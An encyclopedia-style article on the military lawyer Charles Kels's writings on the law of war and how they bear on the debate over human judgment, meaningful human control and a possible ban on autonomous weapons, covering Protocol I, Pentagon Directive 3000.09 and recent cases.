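# Charles Kels on human judgment and control over autonomous weapons

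## Charles Kels and the legal background

Charles G. Kels is an American lawyer who has served as a judge advocate (a military lawyer) in the US Air Force Reserve and as an attorney for the Department of Homeland Security. He writes about the law of war, the international rules on how armed conflicts may be fought, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Governments, campaigners and military lawyers disagree about how much human judgment this law requires when a force uses autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. They also disagree about whether a new treaty should ban some of these weapons.

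Kels has written on drones, targeted killing, the definition of armed conflict and the war powers of Congress. None of these writings addresses autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, and his job is not evidence of his position on them. But the writings show how he understands the law that any such weapon would have to comply with.

### Career

The author notes on Kels's articles roughly outline his career. When he published *Mixed messages on drone strikes* in Armed Forces Journal (2012), he was a major, an attorney for Homeland Security and an "individual mobilization augmentee" (a reservist who fills a post in an active-duty unit) with the Air Force's Office of the Judge Advocate General. The Regulatory Review, a site on regulation, places him in Homeland Security's Office of Health Affairs and lists eight articles by him, all on matters such as medical privacy, the licensing of doctors, and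 legal liability. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes him as still a major and a senior attorney for the American Medical Association, a post that fits this background.

Kels's rank helps put his posts in order. He was a major in December 2016 and a lieutenant colonel by February 2019, so the medical association job came before the promotion. It is unclear whether that job came before his first known spell at Homeland Security or between two spells there. The latest datable profile, at Just Security, another legal site, describes him as a lieutenant colonel, a judge advocate in the Reserve and a senior attorney for Homeland Security. The profile dates from 27 February 2019 or later, based on the date of a photograph illustrating his article there, but it does not show what he does in 2026.

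Nearly all of these notes include a disclaimer that the opinions are Kels's own, so his articles are not a guide to Air Force or Homeland Security policy.

### Writings on war

In much of his writing on war, Kels complains that officials and their critics confuse the rules on when a state may resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) with the rules on how its forces may fight (*jus in bello*), which are the law of war proper.

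The Obama administration's targeted killings gave him his first example. Officials justified drone strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen on the ground that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Then they added tests that the law of war does not contain: the target must pose an imminent threat, capture must be infeasible, and internal review must amount to due process. In the July 2012 Armed Forces Journal article Kels found each argument reasonable taken singly and the whole incoherent. Under the law of war, as he stated it, belligerents are lawful targets at all times unless they try to surrender, and a duty to arrest first belongs to policing. He wanted the government to describe its elaborate vetting as policy and not as legal obligation. He also wanted it to stop claiming "zero" civilian casualties, since the law requires reasonable precautions and accepts that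 innocent people will die, and since such a standard encourages enemies to use human shields. (The article also goes by the title "Mixed Messages on Targeted Killings", which is how The Wilson Quarterly's *We need clear guidelines for when and how drones can be used* (2012) cited it.)

The drone's technology hardly mattered to this argument. Kels relayed the position of Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, that targeting rules do not depend on the type of weapon, so the same law covers a sniper, a high-altitude bomber and a pilotless aircraft. This position does not necessarily extend to autonomous weapons, because Kels was writing about drones flown by human pilots, whom he called "war fighters", and did not consider machines that choose their own targets.

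Kels broadened his complaint in the Harvard National Security Journal on 6 December 2012, arguing that American policymakers and human rights lawyers were both using the law of war for their own ends, policymakers to expand military freedom of action and lawyers to restrict it. He wrote that soldiers learn it as a code of honour and value clear rules because their work is morally as well as physically dangerous. In his view, the rules have to work for an eighteen-year-old private under extreme pressure far from home, not for an expert who can bend a rule and still know where to stop. He added that critics who object to a war should take that up with the politicians who chose it, because attacking the law of war for its leniency may leave soldiers with no law at all.

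Four years later Kels defended the same view against Adil Haque, a law professor who had proposed lowering the threshold at which violence between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict. Haque held that the law of war only forbids and never authorizes killing, so human rights law can still prohibit what the law of war does not. In *Contextualizing the Debate on First Strikes*, a 2 December post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Kels (2016) answered that the law of war both authorizes and limits killing. He suggested that a speed limit of 75 miles per hour is in some way permission to drive at 70.

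He followed this with two letters. In the first *Letter to the Editor* of Just Security, a response to Haque's "The Laws of War: Their Nature and Moral Function", he compared the battlefield to an ice hockey rink, where players accept blows that would be assault in the street, under rules that players themselves largely developed. Haque replied in *A Right to Fight?*, also in Just Security, that the rules of hockey do not displace ordinary criminal law, which still governs the rink and contains a defence of consent. In the second *Letter to the Editor*, Kels conceded that consent plays a significant role, which weakens the analogy considerably. The concession does not undermine his main objection, that Haque was presenting a proposal for what the law should be as a description of what it is. Kels insisted that any new reading of the law must leave commanders able to convey targeting rules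 decisively amid extreme violence.

The most recent of these pieces, *Congress May Make It Impossible to End a War* (Defense One, 2019), is on a different subject, the American constitutional question of which branch of government may start a war and which may end it. Kels criticized the Senate for voting 70–26 to warn against withdrawing troops from Syria and Afghanistan when Congress had never authorized the mission in Syria.

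### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that can do this still counts as autonomous if a person supervises it and can switch it off. A missile that homes in on a particular ship or vehicle picked out by a pilot does not count, however sophisticated its guidance, because the pilot selected the target.

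Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, defines "fully autonomous weapons" as those that could select and engage targets without meaningful human control, though people disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. A ship's defensive gun that fires on its own while a sailor watches is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, it depends on whether the sailor's watching counts as meaningful control. Much of the apparent disagreement about "autonomous weapons" comes from people using the term for different sets of machines.

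Remotely piloted drones fall outside both definitions when people choose the targets. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, the aircraft at the centre of *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, has a pilot and a sensor operator who sit somewhere else. Whether a drone can fly itself matters little, because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on autonomy over targets. Jang, in the National Security Law Journal, cites a definition of unmanned aircraft that covers both remotely operated aircraft and those that follow pre-programmed flight paths. An aircraft of the second kind could fly itself across a continent and still leave every decision to attack with a person.

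The category of AI-enabled weapons is broader and includes any weapon or targeting system that uses AI for some function. Some AI systems only make recommendations. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, began in 2017 with software that labelled objects in drone video for human analysts and did not fire weapons. The two categories overlap only partly, since a weapon that attacks whatever matches a simple radar profile can be autonomous with hardly any AI.

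People in this debate usually describe the human role with three phrases about a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking.

- With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. A Reaper crew that fires a missile at a target it has identified is the standard case.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun works this way in its automatic mode, in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot.
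- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source.

Even with the Harpy, somebody decided to launch it over a given area and against a given type of target, so "out of the loop" describes only the last stage of the attack. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher examined the legality of that stage in *Out of the Loop*, which credits a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012, *Losing Humanity*, with setting off a lively debate on the subject. Kels published two articles in 2012, one before the report and one after, both about the older argument over drones.

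The term "in the loop" is also imprecise. A person who has a few seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is formally in the loop but may contribute very little. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) examines how people become "enmeshed" with machines in teams that combine machine precision with human awareness of the situation. Alexander's concern is moral injury, the psychological harm that can follow from taking part in acts one thinks wrong. This entanglement also makes it hard to tell how much judgment anyone exercised just by knowing who pressed which button.

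### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, is the main written statement of the rules on targeting. It applies to international armed conflicts. Three of its duties matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the most basic rule. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

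This last rule gives critics of autonomous weapons one of their main legal arguments. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes their objection as one to the weapons themselves, not just to careless use. They argue that if some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable by their technical character to satisfy distinction, using them is unlawful however careful the commander is. This is a demanding claim because a weapon that can't tell fighters from civilians in a city might still be able to hit only warships on an empty sea. The critics have to show that the fault is in the machine itself and would be present wherever it was used.

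Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The comparison depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen. An attack can also satisfy distinction but be disproportionate, for example if it destroys one parked military truck along with the apartment block beside it.

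The third duty is to take precautions. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after the order is given, a force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is the hardest of the three to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall, because circumstances may change between launch and impact.

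Kels summarized these duties briefly and conventionally in the Armed Forces Journal article. He described proportionality as the test that balances military necessity against distinction, and said that together the principles require armed forces to take reasonable precautions.

The United States signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. Much of its content still binds them as customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts the core of distinction, which is that attackers may not target civilians. It also accepts the ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and a duty to take feasible precautions, though not all of article 57's wording on precautions. It has rejected other parts of the Protocol, including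 article 51's absolute ban on reprisals against civilians. The Defense Department instructs American forces in all three duties in its *Law of War Manual*.

Kels, though an American judge advocate, has cited the Protocol as evidence of what states generally accept. In the second Just Security letter, he relied on articles 48 and 51 to argue that, at least in wars between states, combatants may be attacked at any time and place. He wrote in the December 2012 article that the conflict with al-Qaeda was not a war between states. But he also pointed to the Defense Department's commitment that American forces comply with the law of war in all military operations, however lawyers classify the conflict. This commitment makes the classification matter less for soldiers.

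## How much human judgment the law of war requires

The dispute is over two standards, the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the campaigners' "meaningful human control". No known text by Kels discusses either, but the distinction he drew between policy and legal obligation in drone strikes helps in analyzing both. His Lawfare post *Folk International Law and the Application of LOAC in Counterterrorism Operations* treated extra restraint in counterterrorism operations as a matter for the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may fire).

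Neither standard is a rule of the law of war, so neither determines how much human judgment the law already requires. The Pentagon's standard is department policy, which the department can rewrite. Campaigners and many states want a treaty to require meaningful human control.

### Who has to judge, and when

The passage on autonomy in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* starts from the premise that distinction and proportionality bind people. Weapons can't have legal duties, so the law doesn't require them to make legal determinations. At most, a weapon's sensors and software determine a fact, such as whether an object matches a tank. The person who sends the weapon must judge whether using it at that place and time would be lawful. According to the manual, no rule of the law of war prohibits autonomy in weapons, but the duty to take precautions may be greater for someone using a weapon with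 more sophisticated autonomous functions.

The text of Protocol I mostly fits this. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, and does not require them to approve each shot. An artillery officer who orders a barrage on a ridge does not approve where each shell lands, and nobody thinks the barrage is unlawful for that reason.

The same premise gives defenders of autonomous weapons an answer to the common objection that machines lack the human-level judgment that distinction requires. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that such critics misread the principle. If the rule is about where people direct their attacks, a weapon doesn't have to think like a soldier, as long as it hits military objectives reliably enough for someone to aim it at them.

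Some military lawyers go further and argue that article 57 requires an analysis without specifying who must carry it out, so a machine might one day do it as well as an officer or better. This argument is harder to reconcile with the text and with the manual's premise. If the duties bind people, some person must act to fulfill them, and letting software run the proportionality assessment isn't obviously enough.

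Much then depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and sets no limit on their duration or area. Suppose a swarm patrols a province for six hours. A single decision at launch might cover the whole patrol if it counts as one attack, but someone has to judge every strike if each is a separate attack. Under article 51, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. Otherwise, the Protocol gives little guidance, and governments have long disagreed about whether the law requires a person to take part in selecting targets at all.

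The duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military raises a similar difficulty, because it is unclear to whom this must be apparent. A commander who can neither see nor reach a weapon will never learn that anything has changed. The better reading is probably that a commander who picks a weapon that prevents such discoveries has already failed to take constant care. If nobody broke the rule as long as nothing became apparent, an army could escape the duty by using worse communications equipment. A shell in flight cannot be recalled either, but usually only for a minute or so, while an autonomous weapon may be out of reach for hours.

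The law of war as it stands requires a person to make a judgment informed enough to cover whatever an autonomous weapon may go on to do. That judgment gets harder the longer the weapon operates and the wider the area it covers. The law does not seem to require a human decision for each engagement.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, is named after the article of Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 it put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in a paper criticizing the British government's policy on autonomous weapons. The group started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not really in control. The second premise is the reason for the word "meaningful".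 It makes the standard more demanding than requiring a human in the loop, since a person could approve every engagement and still not meet it.

By 2016 Article 36 had a fuller account of what such control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. People must be able to judge and act in time, and to step in if necessary, and someone must be accountable afterwards. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. It wanted "attack" defined fairly narrowly, because a commander can't make a legal judgment about violence whose time and place they can't foresee.

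Others have used the phrase more strictly or more loosely. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group made up largely of academics, wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. Plenty of ordinary artillery fire would fail that test. In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a much milder version, in which operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training. This looks a lot like the Pentagon's policy. Scharre had led the group that drafted that policy, and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for it when the department reissued it.

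Governments mix the vocabularies as well. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists the phrases that Australia's allies use. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight", while an earlier British policy document refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government's preferred phrase is therefore only weak evidence of what it would let a weapon do.

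The choice of phrase doesn't neatly separate soldiers from campaigners either. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army judge advocate, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control. DiNapoli asks how Americans, within their constitutional structure, can govern "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an inherently secretive environment". Politicians often call for a human in the loop. DiNapoli cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, who wanted a "very strong" one. But a person can be in the loop without understanding the algorithm. The problem DiNapoli describes is partly one of American constitutional government, and it would remain even if every strike complied with the law of war.

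### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Hammerton argues in *LAWS Need Laws* that this does not require a human in the loop, though it seems to on a quick reading, and the wording supports that argument. The sentence requires the weapon to allow judgment. It doesn't require anyone to approve a target, and it leaves open how much judgment is appropriate.

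In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States explained to other governments what it meant by "appropriate". It argued that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of fighting, and even functions of the same weapon, and that a computer may perform some of those functions better than a person. It wanted people involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not mean controlling it by hand. War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and strategy, has published an article making a similar defence. The article points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and objects to describing human control in terms of "loops" because this suggests a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

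The standard still has some content. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original directive, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish its engagements in the time its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off. These requirements help commanders exercise real judgment when they decide to launch, which they could hardly do if nobody could predict the weapon's behaviour. Article 36 asks for predictable technology for much the same reason. But the directive lets the department decide how much judgment is enough, while campaigners want a standard that outsiders can hold the department to.

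Senior review is the other main safeguard. Under the 2012 text, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They checked the design, the test plans or results, the safeguards against tampering and the legal review. Three groups of weapons could skip this:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
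- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision, provided they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

The senior officials would thus have to review any autonomous weapon that seeks out and attacks people, but they could approve it. The deputy secretary could also waive every review requirement except the legal review if there were an urgent military need.

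The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, on 25 January 2023 and kept the key phrase. The new version requires weapons to respect limits on area as well as time. It incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, creates a working group to support the senior review, and changes some of the officials who conduct that review. It also extends the exemptions to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacks by equipment such as drones.

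Critics found the revision too modest. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that the revision retains some of the 2012 version's significant loopholes, and notes that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States still had no government-wide policy. Homeland Security, Kels's civilian employer, is also outside the directive.

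The 2023 version seems to have been in force in the summer of 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary from July, quotes its definition as current doctrine. That same month, Tan (2026) called for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the department had presumably not yet done so. It is unclear whether the department has changed the directive since.

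JURIST also mentions the Bullfrog, a weapon the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026 that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The same hardware could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If a marine selects the drone to shoot at, the system is semi-autonomous. If it selects and fires by itself to protect a crewed base while a marine supervises, it is autonomous but can still skip the senior review.

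### Judgment beyond the rules

Both standards leave open why soldiers would still be needed if a machine complied with the law more reliably than they do. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that AI-controlled weapons could follow the rules better than people, but argue that the human capacity to act beyond the rules would still matter.

The point is persuasive because the law of war permits so much killing. Kels has defended the reading that combatants in a war between states are lawful targets at any time and place. A soldier may generally lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep, or one who looks about fifteen and terrified. Some soldiers hold their fire in such cases, but a machine that does exactly what the law allows would always shoot.

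People also break the rules out of rage, fear or revenge. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized combatant who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Given how real soldiers behave, losing human discretion might save more people than it kills. Commanders could also program in some mercy, for instance by forbidding a weapon to attack people at all. But they would have to anticipate the case, and the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky value is often a response to something nobody foresaw.

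How the balance comes out is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Even if Shany and Shereshevsky are right, their argument doesn't show that the law of war already requires human judgment in each attack. They accept that a machine might comply with the law but think something would still be missing, which is a reason to change the law or adopt a stricter policy.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, approaches the problem from the user's side. Deveraux would define human judgment across the whole engagement, so that the decisions leading up to a strike count as well as the last one. This is a more accurate picture of how armed forces work than a finger on a trigger. It also carries a risk, because when designers, testers, planners and operators each supply some of the judgment, each can assume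 that another dealt with the hard part.

### Three cases

Wesley and Poynton offer a useful test case in which a weapon goes out for one hour to attack armoured vehicles within limits set by its users. Because it selects its own targets and its mission is offensive, the directive would classify it as autonomous and require senior review. If it passed, nobody would have to approve the individual strikes. The commander would exercise judgment by choosing the area, hour and type of target, and the weapon would have to stop when it reached those limits.

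Whether meaningful human control would allow the mission depends on the version. Horowitz and Scharre's version would probably allow it. Article 36's might, if the commander had recent information about the area and could call the weapon back. The robot arms control committee's version would require someone to follow events closely enough to react to them, which would remove much of the reason for sending the weapon alone.

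The legal difficulty is mostly about proportionality. Tanks are military objectives and fairly easy to recognize. If refugees come up the road beside a tank forty minutes into the mission, the tank is still a lawful target, and a weapon that is very good at recognizing tanks will strike it. To launch lawfully, the commander needs either good reason to expect that no strike within the limits would cause excessive civilian harm, or a weapon that can detect the refugees and hold off. That may be easy on an empty plain, but in a town an hour is far too long for the mission, and even ten minutes might be.

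A real case from Ukraine had even looser limits. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If only enemy fighters were there, the person who chose the area had already distinguished fighters from civilians, as the law requires. But the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon that kills everything in a field can't spare them.

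Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In its notice of the op-ed (2026), the Asser Institute attributes the deaths to a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip. The institute employs Castellanos-Jankiewicz and is summarizing his article, so the notice does not independently confirm his account, which should be treated with some caution.

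Even if the drone was "steered by a chip", it may not have been autonomous. An operator may have picked the target, with the chip only guiding the drone over the last stretch to protect against jamming. The drone would then be semi-autonomous and, if the directive applied to Russia, exempt from senior review, though the 2012 text prohibits such a drone from choosing a new target when it loses its link. It might also have been under meaningful human control, depending on what the operator knew. If the chip chose the target, the directive would require senior review, and a launch over an inhabited city would be unacceptable under most versions of meaningful human control unless someone could watch and intervene.

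Russia is a party to Protocol I, so the law of war binds it whichever of these is true. Three civilian deaths don't prove a violation by themselves. If the operator aimed at civilians, or someone released a weapon that could not distinguish them from soldiers, the attack was unlawful under either standard, and would have been even without a standard for autonomy.

Human control would not necessarily have saved anyone, either. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by hunting civilians in Kherson province with drones. Those drones had human pilots who could see their victims on a screen. But investigators can question pilots about what they saw and why they attacked. When software picks the target, investigators have to examine who launched the weapon and what that person knew about how it would behave.

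## Kels and the dispute over banning autonomous weapons

No known text by Kels takes a position on banning autonomous weapons, on a treaty to regulate them, or on whether existing law already does enough. But his articles on armed drones discuss when a weapon is wrong in itself, and in them he accepted or rejected premises that people rely on when they argue about a ban.

### Kels on weapons and new law

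Soon after an American strike killed the al-Qaeda propagandist Anwar al-Awlaki in September 2011, Kels wrote an essay on drones for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. He argued that the morality of a weapon depends on how people use it, unless it is designed to inflict gratuitous pain or to target innocents. He proposed judging other weapons by whether, in each situation, using them is at least as discriminating as the alternative. He was unimpressed by the complaint that killing from a distance is dishonourable, and recalled that medieval knights had executed captured crossbowmen for using a cowardly weapon.

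Kels was harsher in The Washington Times on 31 July 2012, where he called human rights lawyers "modern-day Luddites" and warned that their technophobia would lead to deaths by taking away the most precise weapon available. He meant lawyers who wanted to hold drone crews to police standards outside recognized battlefields. They weren't proposing to ban a type of weapon, and the drones had human pilots. Kels also thought there was already good evidence that drones were precise, so his argument doesn't apply to a weapon without such evidence.

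His defence of existing law has limits too, and he evidently didn't object to every addition to it. In the December 2012 article Kels called the law of war the "best and only time-tested system of protections available in war", but he was defending it against people who wanted human rights law to replace it. In the same article he considered a proposal for a new legal category, "transnational armed conflicts", to cover wars against terrorist networks. He thought this category would do much to solve a real problem, though states had not yet recognized the category.

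### The case for a ban

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It made two claims that are easily confused: that these weapons could not comply with the law of war, and that machines should not make the decision to kill. The second could be true even if the weapons complied perfectly.

The report based its first claim largely on the difficulty of judging people's intentions. In many modern wars fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to infer from behaviour who is dangerous. The report gave the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a machine might detect only two armed figures and someone running towards it. Proportionality seemed even harder for a machine to judge,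 because nobody can program in advance an answer for every combination of military advantage and civilian harm.

AI has improved a great deal since 2012, and it is risky to base a treaty on a claim about what machines will never recognize. A better version of the argument is about prediction. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes, and machine learning systems respond to countless features of their surroundings. A commander may know that a weapon did well in tests without knowing what it will do in a particular street. In that case, the commander can't judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons for much the same reason. In its recommendations, it said that they should be ruled out "notably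 because of their indiscriminate effects".

The second claim is moral, although its supporters connect it to law through the Martens Clause. This provision, found in Protocol I and other treaties, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that people treat each other humanely partly out of compassion, which machines lack. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about the clause's legal force. The clause is therefore a doubtful basis for calling autonomous weapons illegal today, but it can still give states a reason to ban them.

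The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* objects on moral grounds that leaving life and death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of those who use the weapons and the dignity of the people attacked. But an artillery crew firing at a map reference never considers its victims as individuals either. The best answer is probably that somebody chose to fire at that place at that moment, usually because of information about who was there, while an autonomous weapon may kill someone nobody knew was there. This is a difference of degree, though, and it shrinks if the commander sends the weapon into a small area for a few minutes.

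The dispute is also about fairness. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Owuamanam (2026) argues that people who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer the most. Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI literally.

Campaigners also have precedents. In March the ICRC (2026) observed that some of the most effective bans, such as the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, came before armies had used the weapon widely. States first restricted anti-personnel landmines, then banned them completely after seeing the harm. Mines are the closest parallel to autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off and nobody decides on the individual attack. They are a mixed precedent, though, as the United States, Russia and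 China never joined the treaty that bans them, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies than blinding lasers were, which makes an early ban harder to get.

Someone who makes only the first claim can accept Kels's comparison and say that autonomous weapons fail it, because a human soldier would discriminate better. The second claim contradicts his view that a weapon's morality depends on how it is used. It also limits how armies may kill enemy fighters, whom he regarded as open to attack at any time and place. Yet an eighteen-year-old private could understand a flat ban on machines that target people, and Kels prized that quality in the law.

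### The sceptics

In 2013, Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote *Out of the Loop*, replied to Human Rights Watch that if autonomous weapons couldn't meet the legal standards, customary law would already forbid them and no new ban would be necessary. He also denied that they were unlawful in themselves, because autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Some autonomous weapons might be unlawful everywhere and others only in some places.

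This is a strong answer to the claim that machines can't comply, at least when that claim is about all autonomous weapons, but it doesn't address the moral claim. Schmitt's point about redundancy is also weaker than it seems, because states often disagree about what customary law forbids, and a treaty can settle the disagreement. A treaty can also prohibit making and stockpiling a weapon, which the rules on attacks don't do.

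Wood responds to the same claim in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Wood argues that critics misread distinction and thinks they also define autonomous weapons too broadly. The breadth matters because the Pentagon's definition covers both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts people through a town. An argument against the drone may not work against the gun, so condemning both requires a reason that applies to both.

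Others defend existing law more generally. Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives the abstract of a chapter by the international lawyer Valentin Jeutner, who argues that comprehensive rules already apply to these weapons. He places them in a line of novelties that includes submarines, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Tim McFarland, whom JURIST quotes, sees no rule in the law of war that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and that the duties fall on people. It still wants a treaty, partly to clarify how existing rules constrain these weapons and partly for ethical reasons. Jeutner and McFarland may be right about current law, but that would not show that states should leave it unchanged.

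These lawyers share Kels's premise that a weapon's lawfulness generally depends on how people use it. His praise for the law of war as a tested system is also consistent with Jeutner's argument. But Kels was comparing that law with human rights law, and never asked whether it was complete enough for machines that select targets.

Heller challenges both claims. Against the moral one, Heller objects that critics speak of a machine "deciding" to kill as if it did what a person does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, gives the good reply that machines can transform the role of human decision-makers even if they don't make decisions as humans do. Critics also don't have to believe that soldiers are especially good. They can argue that people wrote the law of war with human abilities and failings in mind, so the law, though flawed, at least suits the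 flawed people it governs.

Heller answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He calls his argument consequentialist and therefore empirical, because it depends on whether machines or soldiers do better in a given kind of fighting. He expects that machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, and puts the burden of proof on any state that wants to use them. This is a large concession, because a state without evidence could not use the weapon. It also raises the problem of who would check the evidence, since armies rarely let outsiders inspect their test results.

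Heller's argument is the closest of these to the comparison Kels proposed for drones. Both writers compare the weapon with the realistic alternative rather than with an ideal soldier. However, Kels didn't say who should bear the burden of proof, and using the same method doesn't mean he would reach Heller's conclusion about a different weapon.

Kendall (2026) raises a more practical doubt about whether governments could define or enforce a ban. This answers neither of the two claims, since a ban could be morally right and still fail. But the problem is serious because, while inspectors can count missiles, the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which an army could change overnight. Kels shared part of this outlook. He described the history of war as an endless search for an advantage over the enemy and expected America's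 lead in drones to be short-lived, but he drew no conclusion from this about arms control.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most serious proposals now fall between a total ban and no new law. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them, and by requiring human supervision.

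The proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people has received particular attention. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for this ban, partly because of concern about algorithmic bias, but stressed that it would not be enough by itself. On 3 December 2026, a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog called for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) makes the moral claim in its title, and such a ban doesn't depend on showing that machines would break the law.

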